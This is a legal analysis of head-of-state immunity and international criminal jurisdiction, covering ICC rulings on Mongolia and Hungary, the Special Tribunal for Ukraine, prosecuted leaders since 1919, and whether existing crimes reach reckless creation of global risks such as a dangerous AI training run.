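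The four judges ended their analysis with a list of situations in which a claim of immunity would probably fail, but they left out the leader of a non-member state where there has been no referral. Kreß thinks their reasoning covers that case, but he finds the omission confusing. Later ICC chambers may follow the judgment but are not obliged to. The African Union has suggested asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion, and Kreß supports the idea, partly because non-members never agreed to let the ICC decide what other states owe them.

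### Mongolia and Hungary

Putin's visit to Mongolia in September 2024 was one such case. The ICC had issued a warrant for him in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia is a member of the court but Russia is not, and the Security Council had not referred the situation in Ukraine to the court.

Three days before Putin arrived, Mongolia asked the International Criminal Court for consultations under Article 97 of the Rome Statute, which members use when they see a problem with a request from the court, according to the American Society of International Law. Mongolia did not arrest him. It later argued that its request for consultations had complied with the Statute and that Putin had absolute immunity unless Russia waived it (JURIST, *ICC finds Mongolia violated Rome Statute by failing to arrest Putin*, 2024). Outside court, its government also cited the country's dependence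 on its neighbours for energy.

On 24 October 2024 a pre-trial chamber unanimously rejected both defences. Mongolia had asked too late for the court to deal with the matter properly. According to UNN's *ICC recognizes that Mongolia did not cooperate in putin's arrest*, the judges held that no leader can rely on immunity before the ICC and that the court needs no waiver. They added that any duty Mongolia might owe Russia could not override its duty to the court. That last holding is hard to reconcile with Article 98, which is meant to spare member states from choosing between two such duties.

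Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025, some months after the ICC had issued a warrant for him over the war in Gaza. Israel is not a member of the court, whose jurisdiction in the case comes from Palestine's membership. Hungary announced on the day he arrived that it would leave the ICC, but its duties as a member continued through the year of notice. Hungary had ratified the Rome Statute in 2001 but had never made it part of Hungarian law, and its main defence, an unusual one, was that its police therefore had no legal power to arrest him. The government also argued that he had immunity as the prime minister of a non-member.

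In July 2025 another pre-trial chamber found Hungary in breach. Hungary was responsible for filling the gap in its own law, and a state cannot use such a gap to excuse breaching a treaty. Hungary's immunity defence failed, as Mongolia's had.

Both chambers referred the host to the Assembly of States Parties, which cannot fine a government and can do little beyond criticising it. The findings settle how the ICC currently interprets its Statute. They are weaker as evidence of customary international law, because Jordan, Mongolia and Hungary, all members of the court, let the visiting leader go and claimed that immunity entitled them to do so.

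### The Special Tribunal for Ukraine

The newest evidence comes from governments that want Russian leaders tried. The ICC cannot try them for aggression because Russia is not a member. On 25 June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022, signed an agreement to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine.

Article 4(2) of the Statute of the special tribunal on Russian aggression, as published by the Council of Europe, provides that an accused person's position as head of state "shall not relieve such person of criminal responsibility". Article 23(4) removes functional immunity. But under Article 23(5), the pre-trial judge may not confirm an indictment of a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and has to suspend the case until the person leaves office or the tribunal receives a waiver.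 This has the same effect as personal immunity, although the Statute never uses that term. Bondarieva and Protz (2025) report in *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work* that Iryna Mudra, a senior Ukrainian official, drew attention to the term's absence after difficult negotiations.

While a case against a serving president is suspended, the prosecutor can keep collecting evidence and, it seems, can publish the charges, as long as no step amounts to constraint. Unlike the ICC, the tribunal can hold a whole trial without the accused, who may later demand a new one. But it first needs a confirmed indictment, which it can't get while the case is suspended. It could therefore try a Russian general or defence minister who never leaves Moscow, but it couldn't try Putin until his presidency ended.

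The drafters had a more ambitious option, a tribunal without personal immunities. Uribe Bustamante (2026) recounts in *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts* that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for one in June 2024, citing the practice of earlier international tribunals. A post on Just Security had also argued that a serving leader would have no immunity before the proposed court.

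Dere (2026), in *Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred*, argues that the drafters combined Articles 4(2) and 23(5) deliberately and that the two do not conflict. Article 4(2) concerns the office a person held when the crime took place, and Article 23(5) concerns the office they hold when the case reaches the tribunal. He traces the choice to the source of the tribunal's power. Article 1 bases its jurisdiction on Ukraine's territorial jurisdiction, and the tribunal has no authority from the Security Council or from the states whose officials it may prosecute. A court in Kyiv could not try a serving Russian president, so Ukraine could not give the tribunal the power to do so. Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (2026) likewise analyses the leaders' immunity as it would apply before a foreign national court. Politics probably mattered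 too, since governments that finance a court able to try any serving president might reasonably wonder whether their own leaders could be tried.

The drafters' choice to protect serving leaders in Article 23(5) is hard to reconcile with the broad reading of the 2019 judgment. If customary law had never recognised immunity before any international court, they would have had no legal need for that article. Their choice also weakens the appeal judges' use of the Nuremberg Charter, because the tribunal's Statute protects serving leaders despite containing a clause on responsibility very similar to the Charter's. Kreß's narrower theory is easier to reconcile with the Statute, since he never thought a regional court could set immunity aside. The drafters did try to limit the Statute's effect on other courts. Under Article 5, nothing in the Statute prejudices existing or developing international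 law for other purposes.

Uribe Bustamante prefers to focus the debate on how serious the crime is rather than how international the court is. Dere argues that leaders' official acts lose protection in cases of aggression because only leaders can commit that crime, but that this does not remove the immunity of a leader still in office.

The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression cannot try anyone yet. 36 states and the EU created it in May 2026, according to Anderson's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* (2026). Ukraine's parliament voted on 25 November to join the committee that will run it, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026). That made Ukraine the tenth state to finish its national procedures, and at least 16 must do so. Before the tribunal can start work,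 the agreement also requires enough money in hand for its establishment and first year, and pledges for the next two years.

### Courts that a group of states might create

Suppose forty governments set up a court by treaty to try leaders who recklessly endanger the world. They could waive immunity for their own serving and former presidents and prime ministers, and the waiver would be valid under the consent theory.

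Leaders of countries that did not join the treaty would be much harder to prosecute. If the court derived its jurisdiction from its members, as the Special Tribunal does from Ukraine, it would have to wait for a foreign president to leave office. Opening the treaty to every country would satisfy one of Kreß's conditions, but a new crime would not meet the requirement that the offence already exist in customary law. The court would face this limit until states generally, including those that had not joined, accepted the crime.

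Waiting until a leader leaves office might not be enough either. The Special Tribunal can disregard functional immunity with some confidence because aggression is on the International Law Commission's list of exceptions. Reckless endangerment is not on that list, so a former president of a state that had not joined a court for that offence could still claim the immunity.

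## Which leaders have faced international courts, and which stay out of reach?

If a court rules that a president has no immunity, a prosecutor can seek a warrant, but someone still has to make the arrest. International courts, or governments planning one, have accused more than a dozen national leaders since 1919. So far, no court has had a leader arrested while they were firmly in power.

### The record since 1919

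Thirteen of the best-known cases are below. The third column goes by the date of the first public indictment, warrant or summons.

| Leader | Court | In office when charged? | Conduct charged | How custody came about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm II, Germany | Special tribunal planned in 1919 | No | "Supreme offence" against morality and treaties | None; the Netherlands refused to hand him over | No trial; died in 1941 |
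| Karl Dönitz, Germany | Nuremberg tribunal | No | Aggressive war and war crimes, mainly as naval commander | British troops arrested him after Germany's defeat in 1945 | Conviction in 1946; ten years |
| Jean Kambanda, Rwanda | UN tribunal for Rwanda | No | Genocide and crimes against humanity | Kenya arrested him in 1997 | Guilty plea; life sentence in 1998 |
| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia | UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | Yes, 1999 | Deportation, murder and persecution in Kosovo; later also crimes in Croatia and Bosnia, including genocide | Serbia's new government handed him over in 2001 | Died in 2006 before a verdict |
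| Charles Taylor, Liberia | Special Court for Sierra Leone | Yes, 2003 | War crimes and crimes against humanity by rebels he supported | Nigeria, his place of exile, gave him up in 2006 | Conviction in 2012; 50 years |
| Hissène Habré, Chad | Extraordinary African Chambers, in Senegal | No | Torture, war crimes and crimes against humanity | Senegal, his place of exile, arrested him in 2013 | Conviction in 2016; life sentence |
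| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | ICC | Yes, 2011 | Murder and persecution of protesters and dissidents | None | Rebels killed him in October 2011 |
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | ICC | Yes, 2009 | Genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur | None; Sudan has not handed him over | Warrants outstanding |
| Uhuru Kenyatta, Kenya | ICC | No; became president in 2013, two years later | Crimes against humanity after the 2007 election | None; he answered a summons | Prosecutor dropped the charges in 2014 |
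| Laurent Gbagbo, Ivory Coast | ICC | No | Crimes against humanity after the 2010 election | His rival's forces captured him in 2011 and the new government sent him to The Hague | Acquittal in 2019 |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | ICC | Yes, 2023 | Deportation of children from occupied Ukraine | None | Warrant outstanding |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | ICC | Yes, 2024 | Starvation as a method of warfare, murder and persecution in Gaza | None | Warrant outstanding |
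| Rodrigo Duterte, Philippines | ICC | No | Murder and attempted murder in a "war on drugs" | His successor's government handed him over in March 2025 | Trial opened on 30 November 2026 |

Courts convicted four of the thirteen: Dönitz, Kambanda, Taylor and Habré. None of those convictions came from the ICC, which opened in 2002. Duterte's trial is only the second of a former president over crimes allegedly committed in power, according to AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians'* (2026), and a verdict is unlikely before 2028. He is 81 and has pleaded not guilty.

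Six of the thirteen leaders were in office when the charges against them became public, and none of the six was arrested before losing power. Milošević entered custody about two years after his indictment and Taylor about three years after his, and both later stood trial. Soldiers captured Dönitz and Gbagbo while each still claimed to govern, but both had already lost a war, and they were charged months after their capture.

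Kenyatta is the only serving president who has appeared before the ICC. He attended a hearing in October 2014, after temporarily handing his powers to his deputy. Two months later the prosecutor dropped the case, saying that Kenya's government had withheld records and that witnesses had been pressured. Because a government controls much of the evidence, it can protect its leader without refusing to arrest him. In the example of the president and the laboratory, the government would hold the advisers' memo.

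### What changed before the arrests

In most cases the leader first lost power, and then a government saw more to gain from handing them over than from protecting them. Serbian voters and protesters removed Milošević in October 2000. The United States made aid to the new government conditional on cooperation with the tribunal, and Serbia flew him to The Hague on 28 June 2001, the day before an international aid conference for the country.

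Taylor was at peace talks in Ghana when the Sierra Leone court published his indictment in June 2003, and Ghana let him go home. He resigned that August with rebels shelling his capital, and Nigeria gave him asylum. In March 2006 Liberia's new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to return him. Nigerian border guards caught him a few days later as he tried to reach Cameroon.

Habré lived in Senegal for more than twenty years after his overthrow. Belgium, which wanted to try him, sued Senegal at the ICJ under the Torture Convention, and in July 2012 the judges ordered Senegal to prosecute him without further delay or extradite him. He was arrested a year later. The judgment probably wasn't the only cause, since Senegal had also elected a new president in spring 2012, but this is a rare case in which a lawsuit between two states helped put a former ruler on trial.

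Duterte lost his protection when his family fell out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Duterte's lawyer complained in court that Marcos had once pledged never to cooperate with the ICC, according to ABC News' *Duterte defense tells International Criminal Court drug war killings aren't crimes* (2026).

A change of government isn't always enough to bring a former leader before an international court. Sudan's army overthrew al-Bashir but never sent him to The Hague. Some of the generals had served in Darfur and had little reason to want an international trial.

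Israel may soon be another test. Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, told the country's president on 6 December 2026 that he had formed a government, and a confidence vote was due within days (Lubell and Scheer, 2026, *Israel's Eisenkot announces new government, set to unseat Netanyahu*). But Israel is not an ICC member, so a new government would have no treaty duty to surrender Netanyahu. The case is also moving slowly in The Hague. Judges must next confirm the charges, but 21 months after the warrants, prosecutors had given no sign of asking them to (Opinio Juris, 2026, *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges*).

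Two leaders of Kosovo, neither of them in the table, surrendered voluntarily. Prime Minister Ramush Haradinaj resigned in March 2005 and President Hashim Thaçi in November 2020, each on learning of an indictment, and both went to The Hague almost at once. Kosovo depended heavily on Western protection throughout, which made it hard for them to refuse. No outside power has that kind of leverage over the United States or China.

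### Charges of violence

Nobody in the table was charged with creating a risk. Most were accused of ordering, organising or assisting violence that had already happened. In Duterte's case, the deputy prosecutor told the judges that Duterte had been "clear and unapologetic" about his aim of neutralising alleged criminals, including by murder (Gavilan, 2026, *ICC deputy prosecutor*).

Some of the charges do come closer to risk:

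- **Taylor.** He sent weapons and other help to rebels in Sierra Leone. Under the test his judges applied, it was enough for him to be aware of a substantial likelihood that his help would assist crimes. The rebels did commit the crimes, however, and the judges found that he knew about them.
- **Netanyahu.** The ICC's judges also hold him responsible for two attacks on civilians that, in their view, he could have prevented and did not, according to IsraelInfo's *Почти невыездной премьер* (2026). He is accused of an omission, but the attacks took place.
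- **Kambanda.** He admitted that he was asked to protect children who had survived a massacre and gave no answer. Killers murdered them the same day.
- **Duterte.** Some of the alleged victims survived, so part of the case is for attempted murder. An attempt does not require a death, but the attacker must have meant to kill.

Unlike all four leaders, the president who orders the training run does not want victims, and there will be none if the run ends safely.

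Wilhelm's case is unusual because he was charged with something that was not a crime in 1914. Article 227 of the Treaty of Versailles charged him with "a supreme offence against international morality and the sanctity of treaties", largely for invading neutral Belgium. It provided for one judge each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Wilhelm had fled to the Netherlands, which had been neutral and had not signed the treaty, and the Dutch government refused twice in 1920 to hand him over. The government wrote that it could support a future international court that applied laws older than the acts it judged. A charge of endangering the world would meet the same objection today.

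Duterte's lawyer told the judges that no court in The Hague had ever secured a conviction for crimes against humanity committed outside an armed conflict, ABC News reported. The Rome Statute does not require an armed conflict for that charge, so his argument rests on precedent. But if prosecutors cannot win a conventional case over thousands of peacetime shootings, they would be unlikely to win one over a laboratory accident.

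### Territory, nationality and the Security Council

The ICC needs a legal link to each case. The seven ICC defendants in the table came within its jurisdiction in different ways:

- Kenyatta and Duterte were nationals of member states, accused of crimes in their own countries.
- Ivory Coast had not yet joined when Gbagbo's alleged crimes took place, but it had accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration.
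- Putin and Netanyahu lead non-members, and the link is the territory where the alleged crimes took place. Ukraine accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration and became a member in 2025. Palestine joined in 2015.
- The Security Council referred the situations in Darfur and Libya, which brought in al-Bashir and Gaddafi.

A referral needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom). The Council has made only two referrals, Sudan and Libya. In May 2014 thirteen members voted to refer Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Both referrals also denied the court jurisdiction over nationals of other states outside the court who took part in authorised operations in Sudan or Libya, a condition the United States wanted.

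A Security Council veto can block a referral, but not a case that rests on territory or nationality. Russia could not veto Putin's warrant because the prosecutor did not need a referral.

The United States objects that a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it. The usual reply is that the Rome Statute places no duty on the United States. A Dutch court may try an American for a murder in Amsterdam, and the Netherlands can let an international court do the job instead. Lissowsky and Schmitt (2026), in *Der ICC zwischen Recht und Macht*, make a similar case for the Russian and Israeli warrants, which rest on alleged crimes on members' territory. (Bertram Schmitt was an ICC judge until 2025.)

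That reply works well for a soldier who shoots a prisoner in a member state, but less well for a president, because a trial over government policy comes close to judging the state itself, which never consented. The ICC has nonetheless applied the territorial rule for years. Its judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan, a member, that could have covered alleged torture by Americans.

### The exemption for aggression

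The court can try a leader of a non-member for three of its four crimes if the conduct took place on a member's territory. The exception is aggression. When the members added a definition of aggression in 2010, permanent members of the Security Council wanted the Council to decide which cases could go ahead, but most other governments refused. Under the compromise in Article 15 *bis*, the court cannot try aggression by nationals of a non-member, or on a non-member's territory, unless the Council refers the situation.

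This is a large gap, because aggression is the one crime that only leaders can commit, meaning people able to control or direct a state's political or military action. Ukraine and its allies set up the Special Tribunal to fill this gap for the Russian invasion.

The exemption could also matter for technology. Suppose one government bombs another's data centres to stop a training run it considers too dangerous. The attack might well be aggression. If either country is outside the ICC, the court could try the leader who ordered the attack for that crime only after a Security Council referral, which any permanent member could veto. The ordinary territorial rule would still apply to war crimes committed during the attack.

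### American, Chinese and British leaders

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are among the hardest for the court to reach. According to Lissowsky and Schmitt, both were among the seven states that voted against the Rome Statute in 1998, while 120 voted for it. Neither has joined, and each can veto a referral of its own leader. An American or Chinese president who orders a dangerous project at home, with no effects abroad, is in practice outside the court's jurisdiction.

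A British prime minister is more exposed to the ICC. The United Kingdom, which hosts major AI research, is a member, so the court has jurisdiction over its nationals wherever they act, and Britain's Security Council veto does not change that. The same applies to a French president and to the leaders of Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have no veto. The court could still act only if the conduct was one of the four crimes it covers and national courts were not genuinely dealing with the case.

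A project run by a non-member could still have a link to a member's territory. For example, part of the training might run in a data centre in Norway or Japan, or staff might carry out experiments there. If a crime took place partly in that data centre, the judges could have jurisdiction over everyone who took part, including a president who gave the order from abroad. A government worried about this could keep the work at home, so harm that crosses a border on its own is probably the more important link.

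### A crime that crosses a border

The ICC's main ruling on crimes that cross borders concerned the Rohingya. In 2017, operations by Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Most of the violence happened in Myanmar, which was not a member of the court and which the Security Council had not referred to it. In April 2018, the prosecutor asked the judges whether the court had jurisdiction because Bangladesh had been a member since 2010.

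On 6 September 2018 a majority of the pre-trial chamber said yes. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The court has territorial jurisdiction where the "conduct in question" took place in a member state.
2. Deportation means forcing people out of an area where they are lawfully present and across an international border. If they stay inside the country, the crime is a different one, forcible transfer.
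3. Crossing the border is therefore part of the crime of deportation, and the Rohingya completed the crossing in Bangladesh.
4. It is enough if at least one element of a crime, or part of it, occurs on a member's territory.

One judge dissented, mainly because he thought the request was premature. In November 2019, another chamber authorised a full investigation. It added that "conduct" can include the consequences that make up a crime, such as the victim's death in a killing. It did not define how far "conduct" extends for every other crime.

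The idea is older than the ICC. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey tried the French officer of the watch for involuntary manslaughter, and France objected. In 1927 the world court at the time ruled, on its president's casting vote, that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, because the fatal effects occurred on a Turkish ship. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, but many countries still claim jurisdiction where an element of a crime occurs on their territory. The officer was accused of carelessness, so his case is closer to a laboratory accident than the expulsion of the Rohingya is.

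Suppose a virus escapes from a government laboratory in a non-member state and kills people in Bangladesh. If the charge includes death as an element, as murder does, part of the crime occurred on a member's territory. Under the 2019 reasoning, that could well satisfy the territorial requirement. The same argument would apply if an AI system running on servers abroad shut down hospitals in Germany. The court has 125 members, so a disaster that spread worldwide would almost certainly kill people in some of them.

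The argument has several weak points. The fear, border closures and economic losses that an outbreak causes would not support it, because they are not elements of murder. Judges might also hesitate to treat an unintended escape like an expulsion whose purpose was to push people over a border. Even if the court had jurisdiction, the prosecutor would still have to prove every element of one of its crimes, including what the president intended or knew.

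A near miss is even harder to prosecute. If the virus never leaves the laboratory, or the training run ends safely, nothing has happened in a member state that counts as part of an existing crime. The ruling therefore helps mainly after a catastrophe.

The wording of a new crime could change this. If endangerment were defined as putting people in serious danger, a prosecutor could argue that the danger existed wherever those people were, including in member states. No international court has ruled on such an argument. Governments that haven't joined the ICC would surely resist it, since it would give the court a basis for jurisdiction over almost any decision with global risks.

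### Pressure on the court

All of this assumes that the ICC can keep working. American pressure on the court began with individuals. Under an order President Trump signed in February 2025, the United States had sanctioned more than a dozen people by October 2026, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. Those sanctioned lose the right to visit New York, and Lissowsky and Schmitt also describe closed bank accounts, blocked credit cards, phones that no longer work properly, and European banks that refuse even payments in euros within Europe.

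The US Treasury put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to operate. A licence allows transactions that keep the court running, but it expires on 7 April 2027. The State Department said this would give the members time to address American concerns, chiefly the court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis.

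The court and its members have tried to cope with US sanctions. The ICC is replacing Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, and in 2025 it paid salaries months in advance. Three of its judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some people out, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

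At that meeting, on 7 December, they agreed to create a contact group of up to eleven members to talk to non-members, with lifting the sanctions as its priority, van den Berg reported. They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political or military leaders. Such limits could shield heads of state from prosecution.

Russia responded to the ICC's warrant for Putin by prosecuting the court's officials. On 12 December 2025 a Moscow court convicted nine of them in their absence and sentenced them to up to 15 years. UN experts called the convictions void, partly because the Rome Statute gives ICC officials immunity. Caleb Wheeler, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Judicial Independence Under Threat* (2026), also considers the judgment illegitimate but rejects that reason, because Russia never joined the Statute and so isn't bound by its immunity rules. He is probably right,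 but his argument is awkward for the ICC because it closely resembles the one non-members use against its warrants.

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and jointly warned the ICC against "abusing its jurisdiction", according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction.’* (2026). By IsraelInfo's account, they also declared that the consent of states and the immunity of their officials are paramount. Trump said afterwards that the court has "fake power" because it has no strength behind it. The declaration does not change customary law. But all three countries, two of which lead the world in AI, are permanent members of the Security Council, so the Council could refer a dangerous AI project to the ICC only if each of them consented or at least abstained.

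So far, withdrawals have damaged the International Criminal Court less than the sanctions threaten to. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both while the prosecutor was examining their governments' conduct. The Sahel states and others have since announced that they will leave too. Hungary's parliament revoked the country's withdrawal in May 2026, after Viktor Orbán lost power and before the withdrawal took effect.

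A government that planned something reckless could also leave the court first, but the court would keep jurisdiction over anything it did before the exit took effect. As president, Duterte announced the Philippines' withdrawal, and he is now on trial for killings that took place while the country was still a member.

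## Do today's international crimes cover the creation of a risk?

Suppose a new government has sent the president who ordered the training run to The Hague, and nobody disputes the ICC's jurisdiction. If the run ended safely, there is almost certainly no crime to charge. Even if the system went on to kill a million people, a conviction would be unlikely, because the Rome Statute generally requires the accused to have meant the harm or been nearly certain it would happen. Its crimes also have to occur in particular settings, such as a war or an attack on civilians, and a training run in a peacetime laboratory is not part of either.

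### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, in the text published by the International Criminal Court, describes the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove. Unless another provision sets a different standard, the accused must have acted with "intent and knowledge". The article defines these separately for different parts of a crime:

- A person intends their conduct if they mean to engage in it.
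- A person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, for instance that the people in a building are civilians.
- A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The president plainly meant to give the order but did not want the deaths, so the case depends on those last eight words.

Criminal lawyers distinguish several attitudes to a death. An assassin wants it. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but he knows they will, which lawyers call oblique intention. A driver who races through a village at night, foreseeing that someone might die, is reckless. The rough equivalent of recklessness in continental Europe is *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a harm as possible and accepting it. Article 30 clearly covers the assassin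 and the bomber, but the ICC's judges have had to decide whether it also covers people like the driver.

### Bemba and Lubanga

In October 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement, sent fighters to the Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. Over the next few months some of them murdered, raped and looted. The ICC's prosecutor wanted to try Bemba for these crimes as if he had committed them himself, jointly with the president. The evidence included his troops' behaviour on earlier missions, one of them in the same country in 2001. That behaviour was a kind of warning, somewhat like the advisers' memo.

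The judges decided in June 2009 that this was not enough. According to the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), Bemba could have intended the crimes only if he knew they were a virtually certain result of the plan, so recklessness was not sufficient. The judges took "virtual certainty" to mean that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it.

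The judges' best argument is that the drafters wrote "will occur", when they could have written "may occur" if a possibility was enough. The judges also relied on the drafting history. A paragraph defining recklessness first appeared in a 1996 compilation of proposals and survived until a working group deleted it at the Rome conference in 1998. The deletion proves a little less than the judges suggested, because the paragraph would have applied only to crimes that expressly allowed recklessness. But a note to the same draft gave intention and knowledge as the general rule for all other crimes, so the history still supports the judges' reading. Article 22's rule that crimes be interpreted strictly also supports it.

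The ICC had at first taken a looser view. Thomas Lubanga led a militia in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, that used children under 15 as soldiers. When judges sent him to trial in 2007, they accepted *dolus eventualis*, which let them infer intent if the accused knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. If the risk was low, the accused must have clearly or expressly accepted the result. Under that test, a president who ordered the run after reading about a 10 percent chance of mass deaths might have risked conviction.

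In the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), the trial judges dropped *dolus eventualis*, agreeing with the Bemba decision that the Statute excludes it. The majority then made the standard less clear by explaining that people can only ever know of a "risk" that something will happen, before adding that "a low risk will not be sufficient". Lubanga argued on appeal that this brought recklessness back under another name. The appeal judges of the ICC (2014) agreed that the word "risk" was confusing and that the trial judges should have avoided it. They reasoned that nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, so the standard is virtual certainty. They found that the trial judges had in substance applied that standard, and upheld the conviction.

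Some scholars had thought Article 30 could include *dolus eventualis*, but after the appeal judgment that is hard to defend at the ICC. The exceptions to Article 30's standard are narrow. In Lubanga's case, for example, the official guide to the court's crimes allowed a conviction if he "should have known" that a recruit was under 15, which relaxes the standard for a fact about the victim but not for consequences.

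### The Yugoslavia tribunal's looser standard

The statute of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had no equivalent of Article 30, so the tribunal's judges drew on custom and national law. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces that attacked Muslim villages in central Bosnia in 1993. His trial judges held that a person who gives an order, knows there is a risk of crimes and accepts it has enough intent to be guilty. In 2004 the appeal judges rejected that standard as too broad, reasoning that it would make any commander who gave an order a criminal, because there is always a chance that soldiers will commit a crime.

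They replaced it with awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying out the order. They had first compared several national systems. Australia's highest court had held that a person who did not intend to kill or seriously injure was guilty of murder only if they knew that death or serious injury was probable. Germany's federal court asks whether the accused saw the result as possible and "not completely remote", and came to terms with it. The same 10 percent risk could satisfy one of these tests and fail another.

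The tribunal sometimes accepted less. For someone who had joined a group with a criminal purpose, it was enough to foresee a further crime as a possible consequence and willingly take that risk. In the case of Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb politician, the trial judges went further. The ICTY's *Stakic Judgement* (2003) states that under *dolus eventualis*, even "conduct of minimal risk" can amount to intentional killing if the killer shows manifest indifference to human life.

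These rulings are less useful against the president than they seem. Stakić and Blaškić were tried over campaigns in which people were murdering civilians, and the question was how closely each man's state of mind was connected to the murders. The president's engineers aren't committing a crime. The tribunal's standard for orders concerns the likelihood that somebody will commit one, so a high chance of an accident does not meet it. Still, Article 30 binds only the ICC, so governments that set up a new tribunal could give it the looser standard.

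### The four crimes

Even a president who knew for certain that people would die would not necessarily have committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, because each of those crimes has at least one other element that the training run probably lacks.

| Crime | Element that causes the difficulty | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such" | The president does not want to destroy any group |
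| Crimes against humanity | A widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians, in line with a policy to commit such an attack | The policy is to build an AI system |
| War crimes | A link to an armed conflict | The country is at peace |
| Aggression | One state's use of armed force against another | The laboratory uses no armed force |

Genocide is the international crime furthest from covering the creation of a risk. The International Criminal Court's definition requires the killer to aim at the group itself, so knowing that members of a group will die is not usually enough. A danger to everyone on earth is therefore harder to prosecute as genocide than one aimed at a single minority.

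A crime against humanity is more plausible, because the "attack" does not have to be military and can be any course of conduct that involves multiple killings or other listed acts against civilians. The lawyer Kate Mackintosh, in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, suggests that a prosecutor might be able to charge the toxic-metal poisoning of people in Cerro de Pasco, a Peruvian mining city, as a crime against humanity. But the prosecutor would have to show that the pollution was an attack on the residents. ICC judges have said that civilians must be the primary object of an attack, not its incidental victims. People who die because a project went wrong seem to be incidental victims.

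Neglect does not easily count as a policy either. Under the Elements of Crimes, which the ICC's members adopted to help judges apply the definitions, a government can in exceptional cases carry out a policy by deliberately failing to act. But the government must consciously aim to encourage the attack by not acting. A health minister who ignores warnings about a leaking laboratory does not meet that test unless the minister wants the leak.

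Conduct must be connected with an armed conflict to be a war crime, so a conflict somewhere in the country would not be enough. The Statute's list of war crimes includes the use of poison, gas and, since a 2017 amendment, biological weapons, but the crime is "employing" them. A scientist who makes a flu virus spread more easily, or a minister who pays for the work, has not employed a weapon, even if the result could be used as one.

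Only leaders can commit the crime of aggression, and the president's office meets that requirement. But the Statute's examples are invasions, bombardments, blockades and similar acts, and the accidental escape of a virus or an AI system is not obviously any of these. The argument for aggression would be much stronger if the president deliberately released one against another country, but the case would then no longer be about risk.

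### Are there already crimes of endangerment?

Two writers who favour new international crimes disagree about whether any existing ones punish someone for creating a danger. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, finds "no precedent for crimes of endangerment" and proposes such a crime for conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction. She accepts that torture is a crime whatever its consequences, but says that every existing international crime requires intention. Mackintosh, who helped draft a proposed crime of severe environmental damage, writes that endangerment liability already "features in other international crimes", but doesn't say which ones.

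The best candidate for Mackintosh is the war crime of subjecting prisoners and others in an enemy's power to medical or scientific experiments that are not for their benefit and that kill them or "seriously endanger" their health. A prisoner who is injected with a dangerous virus and never falls ill is still a victim. This is an endangerment offence by any ordinary definition, so McKinnon's statement is too strong.

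The experiments crime is also a useful model, because Article 30 is much easier to satisfy when the forbidden result is a danger. A doctor who gives a prisoner an injection with a 10 percent chance of death is not virtually certain that the prisoner will die, but is certain that the injection endangers the prisoner. Likewise, given the advisers' memo, the president would be certain of the danger even though the deaths were uncertain. States could therefore punish dangerous decisions without lowering the mental standard if they defined the crime as causing the danger. But the experiments crime protects only people in the hands of their captors during an armed conflict, and under Article 22 judges cannot extend it to the public.

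Another candidate, which applies in wars between states, is the crime of launching an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause civilian or environmental damage clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. The harm does not have to happen, so a commander whose missile fails to explode can be guilty. The crime also requires weighing harm to outsiders against an expected benefit, as the president's case would. But the attacker must know that the attack "will" cause the harm, so a commander who thinks there is a one in ten chance of destroying a hospital is not clearly covered.

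Several other crimes don't require an injury:

- A commander who uses civilians as human shields commits a war crime even if the enemy never fires.
- Declaring that there will be no survivors is a war crime even if the troops spare everyone.
- Recruiting a child under 15 is complete once the child joins, although much of the reason for the ban is what may happen afterwards.
- Publicly inciting genocide is a crime whether or not anyone acts on it.

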